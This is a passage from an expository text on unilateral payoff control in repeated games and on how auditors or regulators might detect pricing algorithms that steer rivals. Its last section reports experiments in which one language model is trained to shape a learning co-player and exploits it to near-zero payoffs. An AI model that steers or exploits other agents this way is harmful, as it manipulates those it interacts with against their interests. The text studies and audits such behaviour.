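Suppose the blue agent is the player and its goal is equal payoffs. It always reaches for a blue coin. It gains 1 point relative to the co-player if the co-player leaves the coin, and loses 1 on average if the co-player reaches too. At a red coin the roles are reversed, so the player loses 1 point relative to the co-player by leaving the coin and gains 1 on average by reaching. The player can therefore equalise the payoffs by doing at each red coin what the co-player did at the previous blue coin.

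### The balance condition

McAvoy and colleagues give a general condition for this kind of control. Let rX and rY be the player's and co-player's rewards in one round, and let λ be the chance of another round. The player enforces αsX + βsY + γ = 0 if there is a function ψ, which assigns a number to each of the player's moves in each state, such that

αrX + βrY + γ = ψ(this round) − λ × expected ψ(next round) − (1 − λ) × expected ψ(first round)

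for every state and every pair of moves. In an endless game, λ is 1 and the last term disappears.

In the coin game, the left-hand side is rX − rY. A suitable ψ is 0 at blue coins, −1 when the player leaves a red coin, and +1 when it reaches for one.

| Round | Expected rX − rY | ψ this round | ψ next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue coin, co-player leaves it | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Blue coin, co-player reaches | −1 | 0 | +1 |
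| Red coin, player leaves it | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Red coin, player reaches | +1 | +1 | 0 |

In each row, the second column equals the third minus the fourth. When we add up all the rounds, every ψ except the first and last cancels. The expected total therefore stays within fixed limits, and the average difference between the payoffs goes to zero.

The expected value of ψ in the next round depends on how the player responds and how the state changes. The co-player's strategy doesn't appear in the equation, which has to hold for each move the co-player could make.

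### Learning to satisfy it

The learning agent uses two neural networks, one for its strategy and one for ψ. After each pair of consecutive rounds, the algorithm measures the gap between the two sides of the balance condition and adjusts both networks to shrink it. It does not train the agent to raise its own payoff.

McAvoy and colleagues trained the agent against 100 co-players, one after another, each with a randomly chosen memory-one strategy, in games that averaged 100 rounds. They then plotted the learned strategies' payoffs against 10,000 random memory-one co-players. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the payoff region shrank almost to the line between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, so the agent had in effect learned tit-for-tat. The coin game gave a similar result.

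In a third game, an agent could give up 1 point to give the other 3, give up 2.5 to give 4, or do nothing. The agents do best jointly when both choose the 3-point gift, which leaves each with 2 points. An agent trained for equal payoffs again produced a line of payoffs, and its co-player would do best by choosing the 3-point gift.

The researchers then set a target that no strategy can enforce in this game, under which the player would always fall short of 2 points by twice as much as the co-player. Training produced a two-dimensional region instead of a line, but the co-player still did best when both earned 2.

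The last experiment used a prisoner's dilemma in which several rounds without payoffs followed each round with payoffs. The co-player also learned, using a standard method that makes profitable moves more likely. Over 100 runs, both agents' payoffs rose on average, but in some runs they stayed low. The payoff regions for one of the low-payoff runs showed that the player had still learned to align the payoffs, but the co-player had failed to find its best reply. An auditor with only the scores from that run would see two agents doing badly and no sign of control.

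The auditor would also need to keep the rounds without payoffs, because the player can use its moves in those rounds to carry the result of one payoff round forward to the next. Deleting them would hide the connection between payoff rounds.

McAvoy and colleagues present this control as a way to prevent exploitation, because the co-player's interests match the player's when their payoffs are always equal. Although the player fully controls the relation between the payoffs, the co-player seems to have little to complain about. But the same algorithm accepts any α, β and γ, so someone could use it to train an extortionist by changing those values.

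Equal payoffs aren't always fair. McAvoy and colleagues treat equal payoffs as a stand-in for fairness only in games where the agents' positions are interchangeable. Dimou and McAvoy study a game in which cooperation costs one agent more than the other, and distinguish equal payoffs from shares proportional to those costs. In that game, an agent can sometimes enforce equal payoffs, but not the proportional shares.

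### Estimating the balance condition from a log

McAvoy and colleagues use the balance condition to train a controller. An auditor could in principle use the same condition to detect a controller, because each term either is a known feature of the game or can be estimated from the player's behaviour. This is an inference from the equation, and the error rates of such a test would still have to be measured.

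The auditor would first count how often the player makes each move after each combination of state and moves, which gives eight response rates in the coin game. With these rates, the balance condition becomes eight linear equations in α, β, γ and the four values of ψ. The auditor can look for the values that come closest to solving them, as the SSE method looks for the nearest extortionate strategy. Requiring α² + β² + γ² = 1 rules out the trivial all-zero solution.

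An agent that always leaves red coins would fail this test for equal payoffs. Its next move is the same whatever the co-player does at a blue coin, so ψ can't offset both a gain of 1 and a loss of 1.

The log has to record the state in every round, and each combination has to occur often enough to estimate the response. A game with 50 states would need far more data than the coin game. If the agent is still learning, its response rates change during the log, so the auditor should test the later rounds separately.

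Failing the test doesn't rule out control. Dimou and McAvoy give a game in which the player earns −1 or −2 by cooperating and 1 or 2 by defecting, depending on the co-player's move. A player that chooses its move by coin toss every round averages 0 against every co-player, yet no ψ satisfies the condition for each move separately. They solve this with a broader condition that uses the probabilities behind the player's choice of move, but a log normally contains only the move.

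### Which relations a player can enforce

Dimou and McAvoy also work out exactly which relations a player can enforce in repeated games with one state. The player needs one move, or random mixture of moves, that keeps αrX + βrY + γ at zero or above whatever the co-player does, and another that keeps it at zero or below.

The game also has to last long enough for the player to make corrections. If the first way of playing gives values from a to A and the second gives values from b to B, the smallest workable chance of another round is

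λ = 1 − (a − B) / max(A − B, a − b),

using the pair that makes this smallest. For Extort-2, the controlled quantity is rX − 2rY + 1. It is 0 or 6 if the player defects and −9 or −2 if it cooperates, so λ has to be at least 1 − 2/9 = 7/9, or an average of 4.5 rounds. The equalizer with target 2 needs only a λ of 1/2, or two rounds on average. For equal payoffs the formula gives 1, which is why tit-for-tat enforces them exactly only in an endless game.

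An auditor can use these limits to rule out some explanations. For example, if interactions stop at random after three rounds on average, no strategy can enforce an extortion factor of exactly 2, although a player might still come close.

A long memory doesn't let a player enforce any additional relations. Dimou and McAvoy prove that if any strategy can enforce a relation, so can one that uses only the co-player's last move and the player's own probabilities of cooperating in the previous round. But a log of moves doesn't record those probabilities. Two rounds in which both players cooperated may look identical in the log even though the player had a 90 percent chance of cooperating in one and 50 percent in the other, and the player may respond differently to each.

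In the additive games described in the previous section, the player needs to know only the co-player's last move to fix the co-player's average payoff. In that section's example, the co-player's move changes its own payoff by 1 point and the player's move changes the co-player's payoff by 3, so the player can do this as long as the chance of another round is at least 1/3.

These results show that simple controlling strategies exist, but a real agent may use a more complicated one.

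### Strategies that keep a running total

*Feedback autocratic strategies in stochastic games* (Ueda, 2026) studies strategies that use the full history of play. The player keeps a running total of the quantity it wants to control, such as its own payoff minus the co-player's. If the total is zero or negative, the player makes the move that keeps it as high as possible in the worst case. If the total is positive, the player makes the move that limits any further rise as much as possible. The crude equalizer that Boerlijst and colleagues described in 1997 works this way.

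One of Ueda's examples is a prisoner's dilemma with a good state, which follows mutual cooperation, and a bad state, which follows any defection. Suppose one-sided defection puts the defector 5 points ahead in the good state and 2 points ahead in the bad one. The player is 1 point ahead in the good state and cooperates, but the co-player defects, leaving the player 4 points behind. If the co-player then goes back to cooperating, the player defects three times, moving to −2, 0 and then +2, before it cooperates again. Tit-for-tat would have retaliated once and stayed 2 points behind.

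In this example, the player defects after some DC rounds and cooperates after others. The running total determines every move, but these choices would look random in a memory-one analysis.

The strategy works if the total can't keep drifting in the wrong direction while the player tries to correct it. Ueda proves that it's enough to check for such drift in every cycle of states the game could repeat. If no cycle allows it, the total never differs from zero by more than the largest one-round change multiplied by one more than the number of states. In the example, this limit is 5 × 3 = 15 points, or 0.015 points per round over 1,000 rounds. The proof assumes that chance plays no part in how the state changes, and checking every cycle can take too long in a game with many states.

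Strategies that keep running totals can also enforce relations that strategies with a shorter memory can't. Ueda considers a prisoner's dilemma that alternates between two states, which reverse the players' advantages, and divides the possible payoffs into 12 cases. Memory-one zero-determinant strategies can equalise the payoffs in four of these cases, while the running-total strategy can do so in eight and in special instances of the other four. An auditor who tested only for memory-one control would therefore miss some controllers.

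An auditor can look for this kind of strategy by calculating the running total for a suspected relation and checking whether the player's moves change when the total crosses zero. A total that stays near zero isn't enough evidence, since two agents that always cooperate also produce one. The log has to include rounds in which the co-player pushed the total away from zero.

### Control without a line

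Liu and colleagues summarise a 2018 framework in which a controller confines the two players' average payoffs to a region with straight edges, rather than to a line. For example, the controller can set a minimum and a maximum for the co-player's average.

An equalizer can easily be turned into a cap. The strategy (3/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4) holds the co-player at 2 points because it exactly offsets every excess and shortfall. If the player lowers one of these probabilities, it still offsets the excesses but no longer makes up the shortfalls in full, so 2 becomes a maximum. Lowering the last probability to 0 gives (3/4, 1/4, 1/2, 0), with these results:

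| Co-player | Co-player's average | Player's average |
|---|---|---|
| always cooperates | 2 | 3.67 |
| alternates | 1.77 | 2.60 |
| always defects | 1 | 1 |

The alternator's result is 0.44 points below the line through the other two. The one-equation test gives 0.25, which is outside the tolerance of 0.15 suggested earlier. A detector that looks for a line would therefore report no control, although no co-player can average more than 2 points against this strategy.

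A test for a cap can use the balance condition with an inequality. It asks whether some ψ satisfies

rY − 2 ≤ ψ(this round) − expected ψ(next round)

after all four outcomes. Here ψ can be 4 when the player cooperates and 0 when it defects. The right-hand side is then 1, 3, −2 and 0, while the left is 1, 3, −2 and −1. Adding up the rounds shows that the co-player's long-run average can't exceed 2.

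The auditor can also find the exact cap for a memory-one player by running the estimated strategy against the 16 fixed-response co-players from the previous section. To allow for sampling error, the auditor can repeat this for many plausible sets of response rates, as in the earlier test of the payoff region's width.

Every strategy puts some limit on its co-player's payoff, so the auditor also has to decide in advance which limits matter. A strategy that always cooperates guarantees its co-player at least 3 points, which is hardly a concern. A cap below 3 matters more, because the co-player then can't earn the reward for mutual cooperation whatever it does.

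Liu and colleagues study bounds in their game with private leanings. In one example, an agent loses 0.01 points when it cooperates while leaning towards defection, and 2 points when it defects while leaning towards cooperation. The strategy (0.602, 0.2, 0.202, 0) is supposed to keep the co-player's average below 1. But working through the paper's equations gives an average of

1 + 0.01 × (share of rounds in which it leans towards cooperation and cooperates) − 2 × (share in which it leans towards cooperation and defects).

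A co-player that always cooperates and always leans that way averages 1.01, so that is the true cap. The paper checked its claim against 10,000 random co-players, a sample that would rarely include one so consistent.

An auditor with only a log of moves and ordinary payoffs would correctly detect control but misjudge the co-player's payoffs. The strategy is almost identical to the equalizer (0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0), so a line test would flag it, and the auditor would conclude that the co-player earns about 1 point whatever it does. With the private penalties included, the co-player's average can be as low as −1.

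In another example, Liu and colleagues describe a player that always earns more than five times as much as its co-player, in a game where mutual defection gives each player −1. This wording can mislead readers too. If both agents average −1, the condition sX > 5sY still holds because −1 is greater than −5, so a player can meet it without earning more than its co-player.

### When the co-player can leave

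Most of these strategies correct an imbalance in later rounds, so a co-player that leaves early can escape the correction. For example, if it defects in the first round against tit-for-tat and then leaves, it ends with 5 points and the tit-for-tat player ends with 0.

*Strategic Exit and Unilateral Control* (Kangas, 2026) shows which payoff relations still hold if either agent can end the interaction after any round. It considers total payoffs up to the exit, for every co-player that stays for a finite number of rounds on average. A relation between the expected totals still holds only if αrX + βrY + γ has an expected value of zero in every round that can occur, whichever move the co-player makes.

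To see why, compare two co-players that behave identically until one leaves and the other stays for exactly one more round. If the relation holds for both, the extra round must contribute zero on average. The same comparison works at any point and for any move in the extra round, so the player can never rely on later corrections.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this leaves only players that cooperate with the same probability p in every round. With UX and UY for the two expected totals, they enforce

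(1 + p)UX + (4 − p)UY = 5(1 + 3p − p²) × expected number of rounds.

For a player that tosses a coin, this is 1.5UX + 3.5UY = 11.25 times the expected number of rounds. Dividing both sides by the expected number of rounds gives the falling line described earlier. Extortion, equalizers and exactly equal payoffs no longer hold. In some other games, a relation involving only the two totals can still hold, and Kangas gives one in which a coin-tossing player makes the co-player's expected total exactly twice its own.

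A co-player that chooses when to leave can do so just before a correction that would lower its score. In a game that stops at random with a fixed probability, by contrast, the player knows how likely later corrections are.

These strategies still work in long relationships when the co-player can leave. The earlier bounds on the expected total deviation, 5 points for tit-for-tat and 4 for the equalizer with target 2, hold no matter when the co-player leaves. A deviation of a few points hardly matters after 1,000 rounds, but it can be as large as the payoffs themselves if the relationship lasts one round. If a tit-for-tat player meets 1,000 co-players who each defect once and leave, it averages 0 points per round and they average 5.

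An auditor therefore shouldn't discard short relationships. Excluding them here would remove exactly the co-players that escaped control.

The auditor should also add up the points and rounds across all relationships before dividing points by rounds. Suppose a co-player always defects against a coin-tosser and leaves the first time it earns 5 points. It stays for two rounds on average and collects an average total of 6 points, or 3 points per round, which satisfies the equation. Averaging each relationship separately and then averaging the results gives about 3.77, because the short, lucky relationships count as much as the long ones.

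Kangas assumes that leaving itself yields a payoff of zero. If a worker loses income by quitting, or a customer gets a better offer elsewhere, the equations change. An auditor would then need to know what each side could expect after leaving, which a log of the relationship is unlikely to contain.

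## A market algorithm that steers its rivals

Competing firms also play a repeated game, and many now let software set their prices. A regulator who suspects that one firm controls its rivals' profits has less information than the auditors in earlier sections. The log usually contains prices or sales but seldom profits, because firms keep their costs private.

### Tying profits together with two quantities

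In the Cournot model, named after the economist who introduced it, each of a few firms chooses how much to produce, and the total determines the price. Ueda, Yagi and Ichinose (2025), in *Autocratic strategies in Cournot oligopoly game*, looked for payoff control in this market. In their simulations the price is 2 minus total output, and never falls below zero. Each unit costs 1 to make, no firm can produce more than 2.5, and a firm's profit is its output times (price − 1). With two firms, three outcomes serve as reference points:

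| Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4, the best they can do jointly | 1.50 | 0.125 |
| 1/3, where neither gains by changing its output alone | 1.33 | 0.111 |
| 1/2, where the price equals the cost | 1.00 | 0 |

The middle row is the Nash equilibrium, the usual benchmark for competition between a few firms.

Suppose one firm wants to force equal average profits. As in the previous section, it needs one move that never leaves it behind its rival and another that never puts it ahead. Outputs of 1/2 and 2.5 have these properties. If the controlling firm produces 1/2 and the rival produces y, each unit earns 1/2 − y, so the controlling firm is ahead by

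(1/2 − y)(1/2 − y) = (1/2 − y)²,

which is never negative. (If the rival produces so much that the price hits zero, it loses more than the controlling firm does.) If the controlling firm floods the market with 2.5 units, the price falls to zero. It then loses 2.5, while the rival loses only y.

The firm normally produces 1/2. After each normal round, it floods the market with a probability equal to its profit lead over its rival divided by 5. After a flood, it returns to 1/2 with a probability equal to its profit shortfall divided by 5. Against a rival that always produces 1/4, it floods after 1.25 percent of normal rounds, and 2.7 percent of all rounds are floods. Both firms earn an average profit of 0.054 per round.

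With several rivals, the same method ties the firm's profit to the rivals' average profit. Ueda and colleagues tested this against nine rivals that switched between two quantities according to random memory-one strategies. They ran 200 sets of rivals for a million rounds each, and the average profits fell on the expected line.

The method can't enforce every relation. Ueda and colleagues prove that no strategy using two quantities is an equalizer here. A rival can always produce nothing and earn zero, so no firm can hold its rival's profit at a positive value. Two-quantity strategies can't extort either. With a baseline of zero, for example, an extortioner would have to lose more than a rival that floods the market, but no firm can lose more than 2.5.

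### One learning rival and two

In another simulation, the rival chose between producing 1/4 and 1/3, and gradually shifted towards whichever earned it more. It learned to produce 1/4 every time, and its average profit approached 0.054. Ueda and colleagues conclude that the strategy promotes collusion, because the firms' joint profit is highest when both produce 1/4.

Only the learner's output looks collusive. The controlling firm usually produces 1/2, so the usual price is 1.25, lower than the 1.33 of ordinary competition, and both firms earn about half their competitive profit.

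The learner also has a simpler reason to cut its output. When the other firm produces 1/2, the learner earns 1/16 by producing 1/4 and 1/18 by producing 1/3. During a flood, producing less reduces its loss. A firm that produced 1/2 in every round, whatever the learner did, would give the learner the same incentive and would earn 0.125 instead of 0.054. Economists call such a firm a Stackelberg leader because it commits to an output and lets the other firm adapt. So the simulation shows a rival adapting to a large, steady output, and the controlling firm could have caused that adaptation without enforcing a line.

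With two learners, the method did not produce even this effect. The controlling firm's usual output is 1/3, and each learner chooses between 1/6 and 1/4. If both learners choose 1/6, each earns 1/18 in an ordinary round, but either can raise its profit to 1/16 by switching to 1/4. Both drifted to 1/4 in ordinary rounds and averaged 0.040, when staying at 1/6 would have earned them 0.050. The controlling firm had tied its profit only to the learners' average profit, so each learner could still gain at the other's expense.

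Other algorithms may do better with more rivals. Wang, Huang and colleagues report in *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Simple Rule-Based Pricing* that simple rule-based algorithms can raise prices in markets with up to five sellers.

### How an unknown cost hides or creates a line

A regulator who sees only the market price can't tell how the firms divide production. A price of 1.25 means a total output of 0.75, which could be 1/2 and 1/4 or 3/8 each. Even with each firm's output, the regulator has to estimate its costs to calculate profits. If the true cost per unit is c and the estimate is ĉ,

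estimated average profit = true average profit + (c − ĉ) × average output.

The error depends on output, so it can make a straight line look curved. Suppose the controlling firm faces three rivals with different fixed outputs, and the regulator estimates every firm's cost at 0.8 instead of 1.

| Rival's output | True profit of both firms | Estimated profit, controlling firm | Estimated profit, rival |
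|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.156 | 0.051 |
| 0.25 | 0.054 | 0.165 | 0.104 |
| 0.4 | 0.038 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

The true profits are equal in every row, but the estimated ones are neither equal nor on a line.

A wrong cost estimate can also make profits appear to lie on a line. For example, two firms might follow the same fixed production plan without reacting to each other, each making 0.2 units in the first season, 0.3 in the second and 0.4 in the third. If one firm's unit cost is 1 and the other's is 0.9, their true profits are 0.12 and 0.14 in the first season, 0.12 and 0.15 in the second, and 0.08 and 0.12 in the third. These three points don't lie on a line. A regulator who assumes that both costs are 1 would calculate equal profits in every season, so the points would fall on a line, and the regulator might suspect that one firm was enforcing the equal profits.

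The regulator can repeat the calculation for a range of plausible costs. But the fit then has four adjustable numbers, the two unknown costs and the slope and height of the line, so matching three or four pairs of profits is weak evidence. In this market, the firms' outputs are more informative. The controlling firm floods the market after 3.2 percent of ordinary rounds in which its rival produces 0.1, and after 0.2 percent of those in which the rival produces 0.4. If the log is long enough, the regulator can see this pattern without knowing either firm's costs.

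### Testing whether a seller could have earned more

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes another way to audit pricing algorithms from their data. The audit measures a seller's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by pricing differently in the conditions it faced. A seller that competes should already charge close to its most profitable price, so its regret should be low.

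There are two main kinds of regret. Best-in-hindsight regret compares the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned throughout. Calibrated regret, also called swap regret, allows a different replacement for each price the seller used. Suppose a seller with no costs charged 4 in half of all weeks and 6 in the other half, with these possible weekly profits:

| Price the seller charged | Profit at 4 | Profit at 5 | Profit at 6 |
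|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 30 | 18 |
| 6 | 28 | 35 | 30 |

The seller averaged 35. The best single price, 4, would have averaged 34, so the seller has no best-in-hindsight regret. But if it had charged 5 whenever it charged 6, it would have averaged 37.5, so its calibrated regret is 2.5.

A log doesn't contain the profits from prices the seller didn't charge, so the auditor has to estimate them. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) estimates them from the seller's own random price changes. The log has to include each price, the sales at that price and the probability with which the algorithm chose it. If a seller charges 5 only a tenth of the time, the test multiplies each sale at 5 by ten. For a price the seller never uses, the test assumes the same sales as at the next lower price it does use. Since raising a price doesn't increase sales, this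 gives the highest regret consistent with the log. Missing data therefore counts against the seller, which has to show that it competes.

Hartline and colleagues' formula requires about 17 million rounds of data for the guarantee to hold with 95 percent confidence, given a regret threshold of 0.05 and five price levels up to 1, each used at least a tenth of the time. They suggest the method for online markets with very frequent sales.

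### Whether both firms can pass

We can apply the same idea to the Cournot market by asking how much more each firm could have earned with a different output if the other firm's recorded outputs had stayed the same.

| Firm 1 and firm 2 | Average profits | Firm 1's regret | Firm 2's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors, each producing 1/3 | 0.111, 0.111 | 0 | 0 |
| Colluders, each producing 1/4 | 0.125, 0.125 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
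| A fixed leader at 1/2, a follower at 1/4 | 0.125, 0.063 | 0.016 | 0 |
| Ueda's controlling firm, a follower at 1/4 | 0.054, 0.054 | 0.087 | 0.0002 |

The controlling firm fails the test because it doesn't choose its most profitable output. Against a rival producing 1/4, that output would be 3/8, so the firm gives up profit in ordinary rounds and far more during floods. The follower passes because its output is already close to its best.

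Whether a regulator can detect a seller steering its rival's prices depends on which kind of regret the regulator tests. Hartline and colleagues construct a market in which one seller leads a learner to charge high prices in a fixed share of all rounds. Like many standard algorithms, the learner nearly always chooses one of the prices that would have earned the most so far. Both sellers earn more than they could in any competitive equilibrium, yet their best-in-hindsight regret approaches zero as play continues, so both would pass the weaker test, which measures that regret. The stronger test measures calibrated regret. If that also approached zero for both sellers, their prices couldn't stay above the competitive level, so this test would catch at least one of them.

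Requiring low calibrated regret of only one seller does not keep prices competitive. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that if one seller adopts any algorithm with a no-regret guarantee and the other then chooses a strategy that does well against it, prices approach monopoly levels, even though neither strategy contains an explicit threat. An audit based on calibrated regret could pass the first seller but would flag the second for exploiting it.

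A learner with low calibrated regret is still harder to exploit. Hartline (2026) explains in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that a leader with a fixed strategy can obtain the Stackelberg payoff against any reasonable learner. A leader that changes its behaviour over time can sometimes get more against learners that guarantee only low best-in-hindsight regret, but low calibrated regret prevents this extra gain.

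Failing the audit doesn't show that a seller controls its rival, because colluders also fail, as does a seller whose algorithm is bad at maximising profit. The fixed leader and the colluders in the table have the same regret, so the regulator has to look at both firms to tell the two cases apart. The audit result also applies only to the recorded run.

Unknown costs also weaken this test, because a seller passes if its regret is low at any cost the regulator considers plausible. The leader's output of 1/2 would be its best choice if its cost were 0.75, and the colluders' output of 1/4 would be theirs if their cost were 1.25. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with two learning algorithms. The sellers usually ended at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the equilibrium prices of 0.50 and 0.55. At the first seller's true cost of 0.1, its estimated regret was about 0.012,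 twice the example threshold of 0.006. At an assumed cost of 0.3, its estimated regret was 0.003, so it would pass if the regulator thought 0.3 was plausible.

### Raising a rival's price by reacting faster

In many markets, firms choose prices rather than quantities, and some can change them much faster than others. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) models a firm whose algorithm reacts to its rival's price before the rival can change it again. The firm rarely rewrites the algorithm, so it is committed to the algorithm's rule. The rival maximises only its current-period profit.

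In their main example, both firms would charge 1.00 under ordinary competition and earn 0.75 each. The algorithm instead follows this rule:

- If the rival charges 2.15, charge 1.93.
- If the rival charges any other price p, charge (2 + p)/3, the most profitable reply to p.

The rival earns 0.76 by charging 2.15. If it undercuts the algorithm, the algorithm immediately cuts its own price, and the rival can still earn at most 0.76, by charging 1.14. So the rival has no reason to change its price from 2.15. The algorithmic firm earns 1.21, more than the 1.00 each firm would earn if they colluded at prices of 2. Consumers are worse off than under collusion.

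The algorithm both controls and steers its rival. Its rule caps the rival's profit at about 0.76 whatever the rival charges, which is the weaker kind of unilateral control described in the previous section. The rule steers the rival to charge 2.15 only if the rival responds to incentives. If the rival kept charging 1.00, the algorithm would charge 1.00 as well.

The algorithm can steer a rival that doesn't know about it. Brown and MacKay also consider a rival that tries small price changes and keeps moving in the direction that raises its profit. The algorithm charges a fixed fraction of the rival's price, about 92 percent in the fastest case. If the rival raises its price by 0.10, it would normally lose 0.075 units of sales, but it loses only about 0.03 because the algorithm raises its price too. The rival's customers therefore seem less sensitive to price than they are, and the rival settles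 at a price of 1.73 instead of 1.00.

A regulator could easily blame the wrong firm by calculating the rival's profit as if the algorithm's price were fixed. In the main example, with that price held at 1.93, the rival would seem able to earn 1.29 by charging 1.31, so its calculated regret would be higher than the algorithmic firm's. But the algorithm would have responded by cutting its price to 1.10, and the rival would have earned about 0.75. Estimating demand from the rival's own price experiments avoids this mistake if each experiment lasts long enough to include the algorithm's reaction.

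The effect weakens with more rivals, but even with ten slower rivals, prices in the model are still 18 percent above the competitive level.

Evidence from real markets supports the idea that pricing speed matters, but it doesn't show that any firm used a coercive rule like the one in the model. Brown and MacKay (2021), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, used hourly data from five large online retailers and found that the retailers updated prices at different intervals. The faster ones appeared to use automated rules. Brown and MacKay's later paper cites two studies of petrol retailers. Assad and colleagues found that prices rose at German stations that adopted pricing algorithms. Byrne and colleagues studied a retailer that could no longer react quickly after a legal settlement, and found that differences in pricing speed raise prices.

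### Telling control from collusion and common shocks

High prices or linked profits can also result from collusion, in which firms jointly keep prices high. *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (2026) argues that the outcome found by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues is non-competitive but isn't collusion. The distinction has legal consequences. MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue that antitrust law can't solve the problem of pricing algorithms that harm consumers without collusion, and propose regulating when and how firms set prices.

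A common shock can link profits without control or collusion. Suppose demand in the Cournot market changes with the seasons, so that the price is 2.0, 2.3 or 2.6 minus total output. Two ordinary competitors would each earn 0.111, 0.188 and 0.284 respectively. Their profits lie exactly on the line of equal payoffs, although neither firm enforces it. A shared rise in the price of raw materials could have the same effect.

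To tell these explanations apart, the regulator needs data on demand and input costs, and ideally an event that affects only one firm. Suppose a fire limits the rival's output to 0.1. An ordinary competitor would expand to 0.45 and earn 0.20, while the rival earned 0.045. Ueda's controlling firm would instead flood the market more often and keep both firms' average profits at 0.031. A firm that gives up this much profit to stay level with a damaged rival is probably following a rule that ties their profits together.

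Such an event doesn't identify collusion by itself, because colluding firms may have agreed in advance what to do after a fire. The regulator would have to examine how each firm responds when the other departs from the usual price. Both firms punish departures in a collusive market that relies on punishment, whereas in a coercive market one firm punishes them and the other pursues only its current profit.

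Correlated prices alone don't show that one algorithm is steering another. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that a broad class of learning algorithms inevitably generate useful information about one another's behaviour, even while learning to compete. High prices can also come from faulty learning, as the title of *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) indicates. The algorithms in the 2025 regret simulations kept no record of past prices, so they couldn't have been punishing each other for price cuts. Their high prices came from inaccurate estimates of what each price would earn.

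A regulator with access to the software can test the responses directly. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, consider an auditor who can freeze each firm's pricing policy so that it stops learning, and then query it. The auditor uses the answers to draw a graph of how one combination of prices leads to the next. In their simulations, certain features of this graph, such as the number of arrows leading into the prices where the firms settle, were strongly correlated with a standard profit-based measure of collusion.

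That measure reflects how high profits are but doesn't identify which firm keeps them there. To test for control, the auditor would query one firm's policy with every price its rival might charge and calculate the profits that could result. This still requires an estimate of costs and a frozen copy of the policy that matches the one in use.

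## Language-model agents that shape other agents

In the market simulations, a learning rival cut its output in response to the firm it faced. An agent can also cause this kind of change deliberately, through opponent shaping, which means acting to steer how a learning co-player changes its behaviour. A shaper may give up points in early games to teach its co-player a habit that earns the shaper more later. LOLA, a well-known early method, calculates how the shaper's moves will alter the co-player's next learning step, so it has to assume a particular learning rule. Later methods don't need this assumption. They train the shaper over many of the co-player's learning steps to maximise its own total payoff across all of them.

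### Training one language model to shape another

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) applied the later approach to large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots. They had two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, each reply with a single letter for its move. Their prisoner's dilemma pays a lone defector 4 points instead of 5 but otherwise has the payoffs used earlier.

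The co-player, an ordinary learner, sees the rules and the previous round. After each 20-round game, it adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine the model's output, to make profitable moves more likely. The shaper also sees a running count of how often each outcome has occurred, including in earlier games. It adjusts its own weights only after five games, to raise its total reward over all five, which includes whatever it gains from changes in the co-player between games.

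After training, each pair played 100 games. The table compares these results with a baseline in which two ordinary learners trained together.

| Game | Co-player's average with an ordinary learner | Co-player's average with the shaper | Difference | Shaper's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 0.10 | −0.90 | 3.96 |
| Matching pennies | 0.03 | −0.99 | −1.02 | 0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 1.01 | −0.99 | 2.98 |
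| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | +2.66 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 | 2.86 | +1.86 | 5.88 |

In matching pennies, one player wins a point if the coins match and the other wins it if they differ. In chicken, each player does best by going straight while the other swerves, but both lose 5 points if neither swerves. In the stag hunt, both do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting a hare is safer. The last row shows a prisoner's dilemma in which the researchers raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6.

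The shaper exploited its co-player in the first three games and helped it in the other two, so an auditor who finds shaping still has to determine whether it harmed or helped the co-player.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper averaged 3.96 points a round and its co-player averaged 0.10, a more extreme result than any extortionate strategy can achieve. An extortionate strategy never pushes its co-player below the mutual-defection payoff of 1, which limits the extortioner to just under 3.67 points in this game. The shaper's co-player had learned not to always defect, even though doing so would have guaranteed it at least 1 point a round.

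The agent may have come to defect too rarely to learn that defecting paid better. The averages imply that by the end it cooperated in over 99 percent of rounds. It played only 100 rounds between updates, so many updates would have included no defections to learn from.

The result didn't depend much on how often the co-player cooperated at first. Co-players that initially cooperated about 75, 50 and 25 percent of the time ended with 0.01, 0.04 and 0.07 points a round, respectively. The shaper had to encourage the less cooperative ones for longer before it could exploit them.

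### What the ablation rules out

The shaper has more information than its co-player, which might explain its advantage. To test this, Garcia Segura and colleagues trained two ordinary learners together and gave one of them a count of the outcomes so far in the current game.

In the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies, the count made no difference. In chicken, the better-informed learner averaged 2.60 and the other learner 1.38, but the two models' starting habits already favoured the better-informed one. In 40 percent of the first rounds, it went straight while the other swerved. When the researchers changed the other learner's starting habits by relabelling its moves N and M instead of S and G, the better-informed learner averaged 1.00 and the other 3.00. A shaper facing a co-player with the same new labels still earned about 3.

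Extra information within a game is therefore not enough to produce the effect. Unlike an ordinary learner, the shaper also remembers earlier games and tries to maximize its total reward over five games. In the main prisoner's dilemma experiment, it also learned at a tenth of its co-player's rate. A slow learner facing a fast one resembles the Stackelberg leader in the previous section, which gained by committing to an output while its rival adapted. Both learners in the ablation used the faster rate, so the ablation doesn't show how much of the effect comes from slow learning alone.

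The experiments also used one small model and two-move games without conversation. Garcia Segura and colleagues note that larger models might be harder to shape or better at shaping others, and that letting agents exchange messages could change the results substantially.

### Shaping an agent whose weights never change

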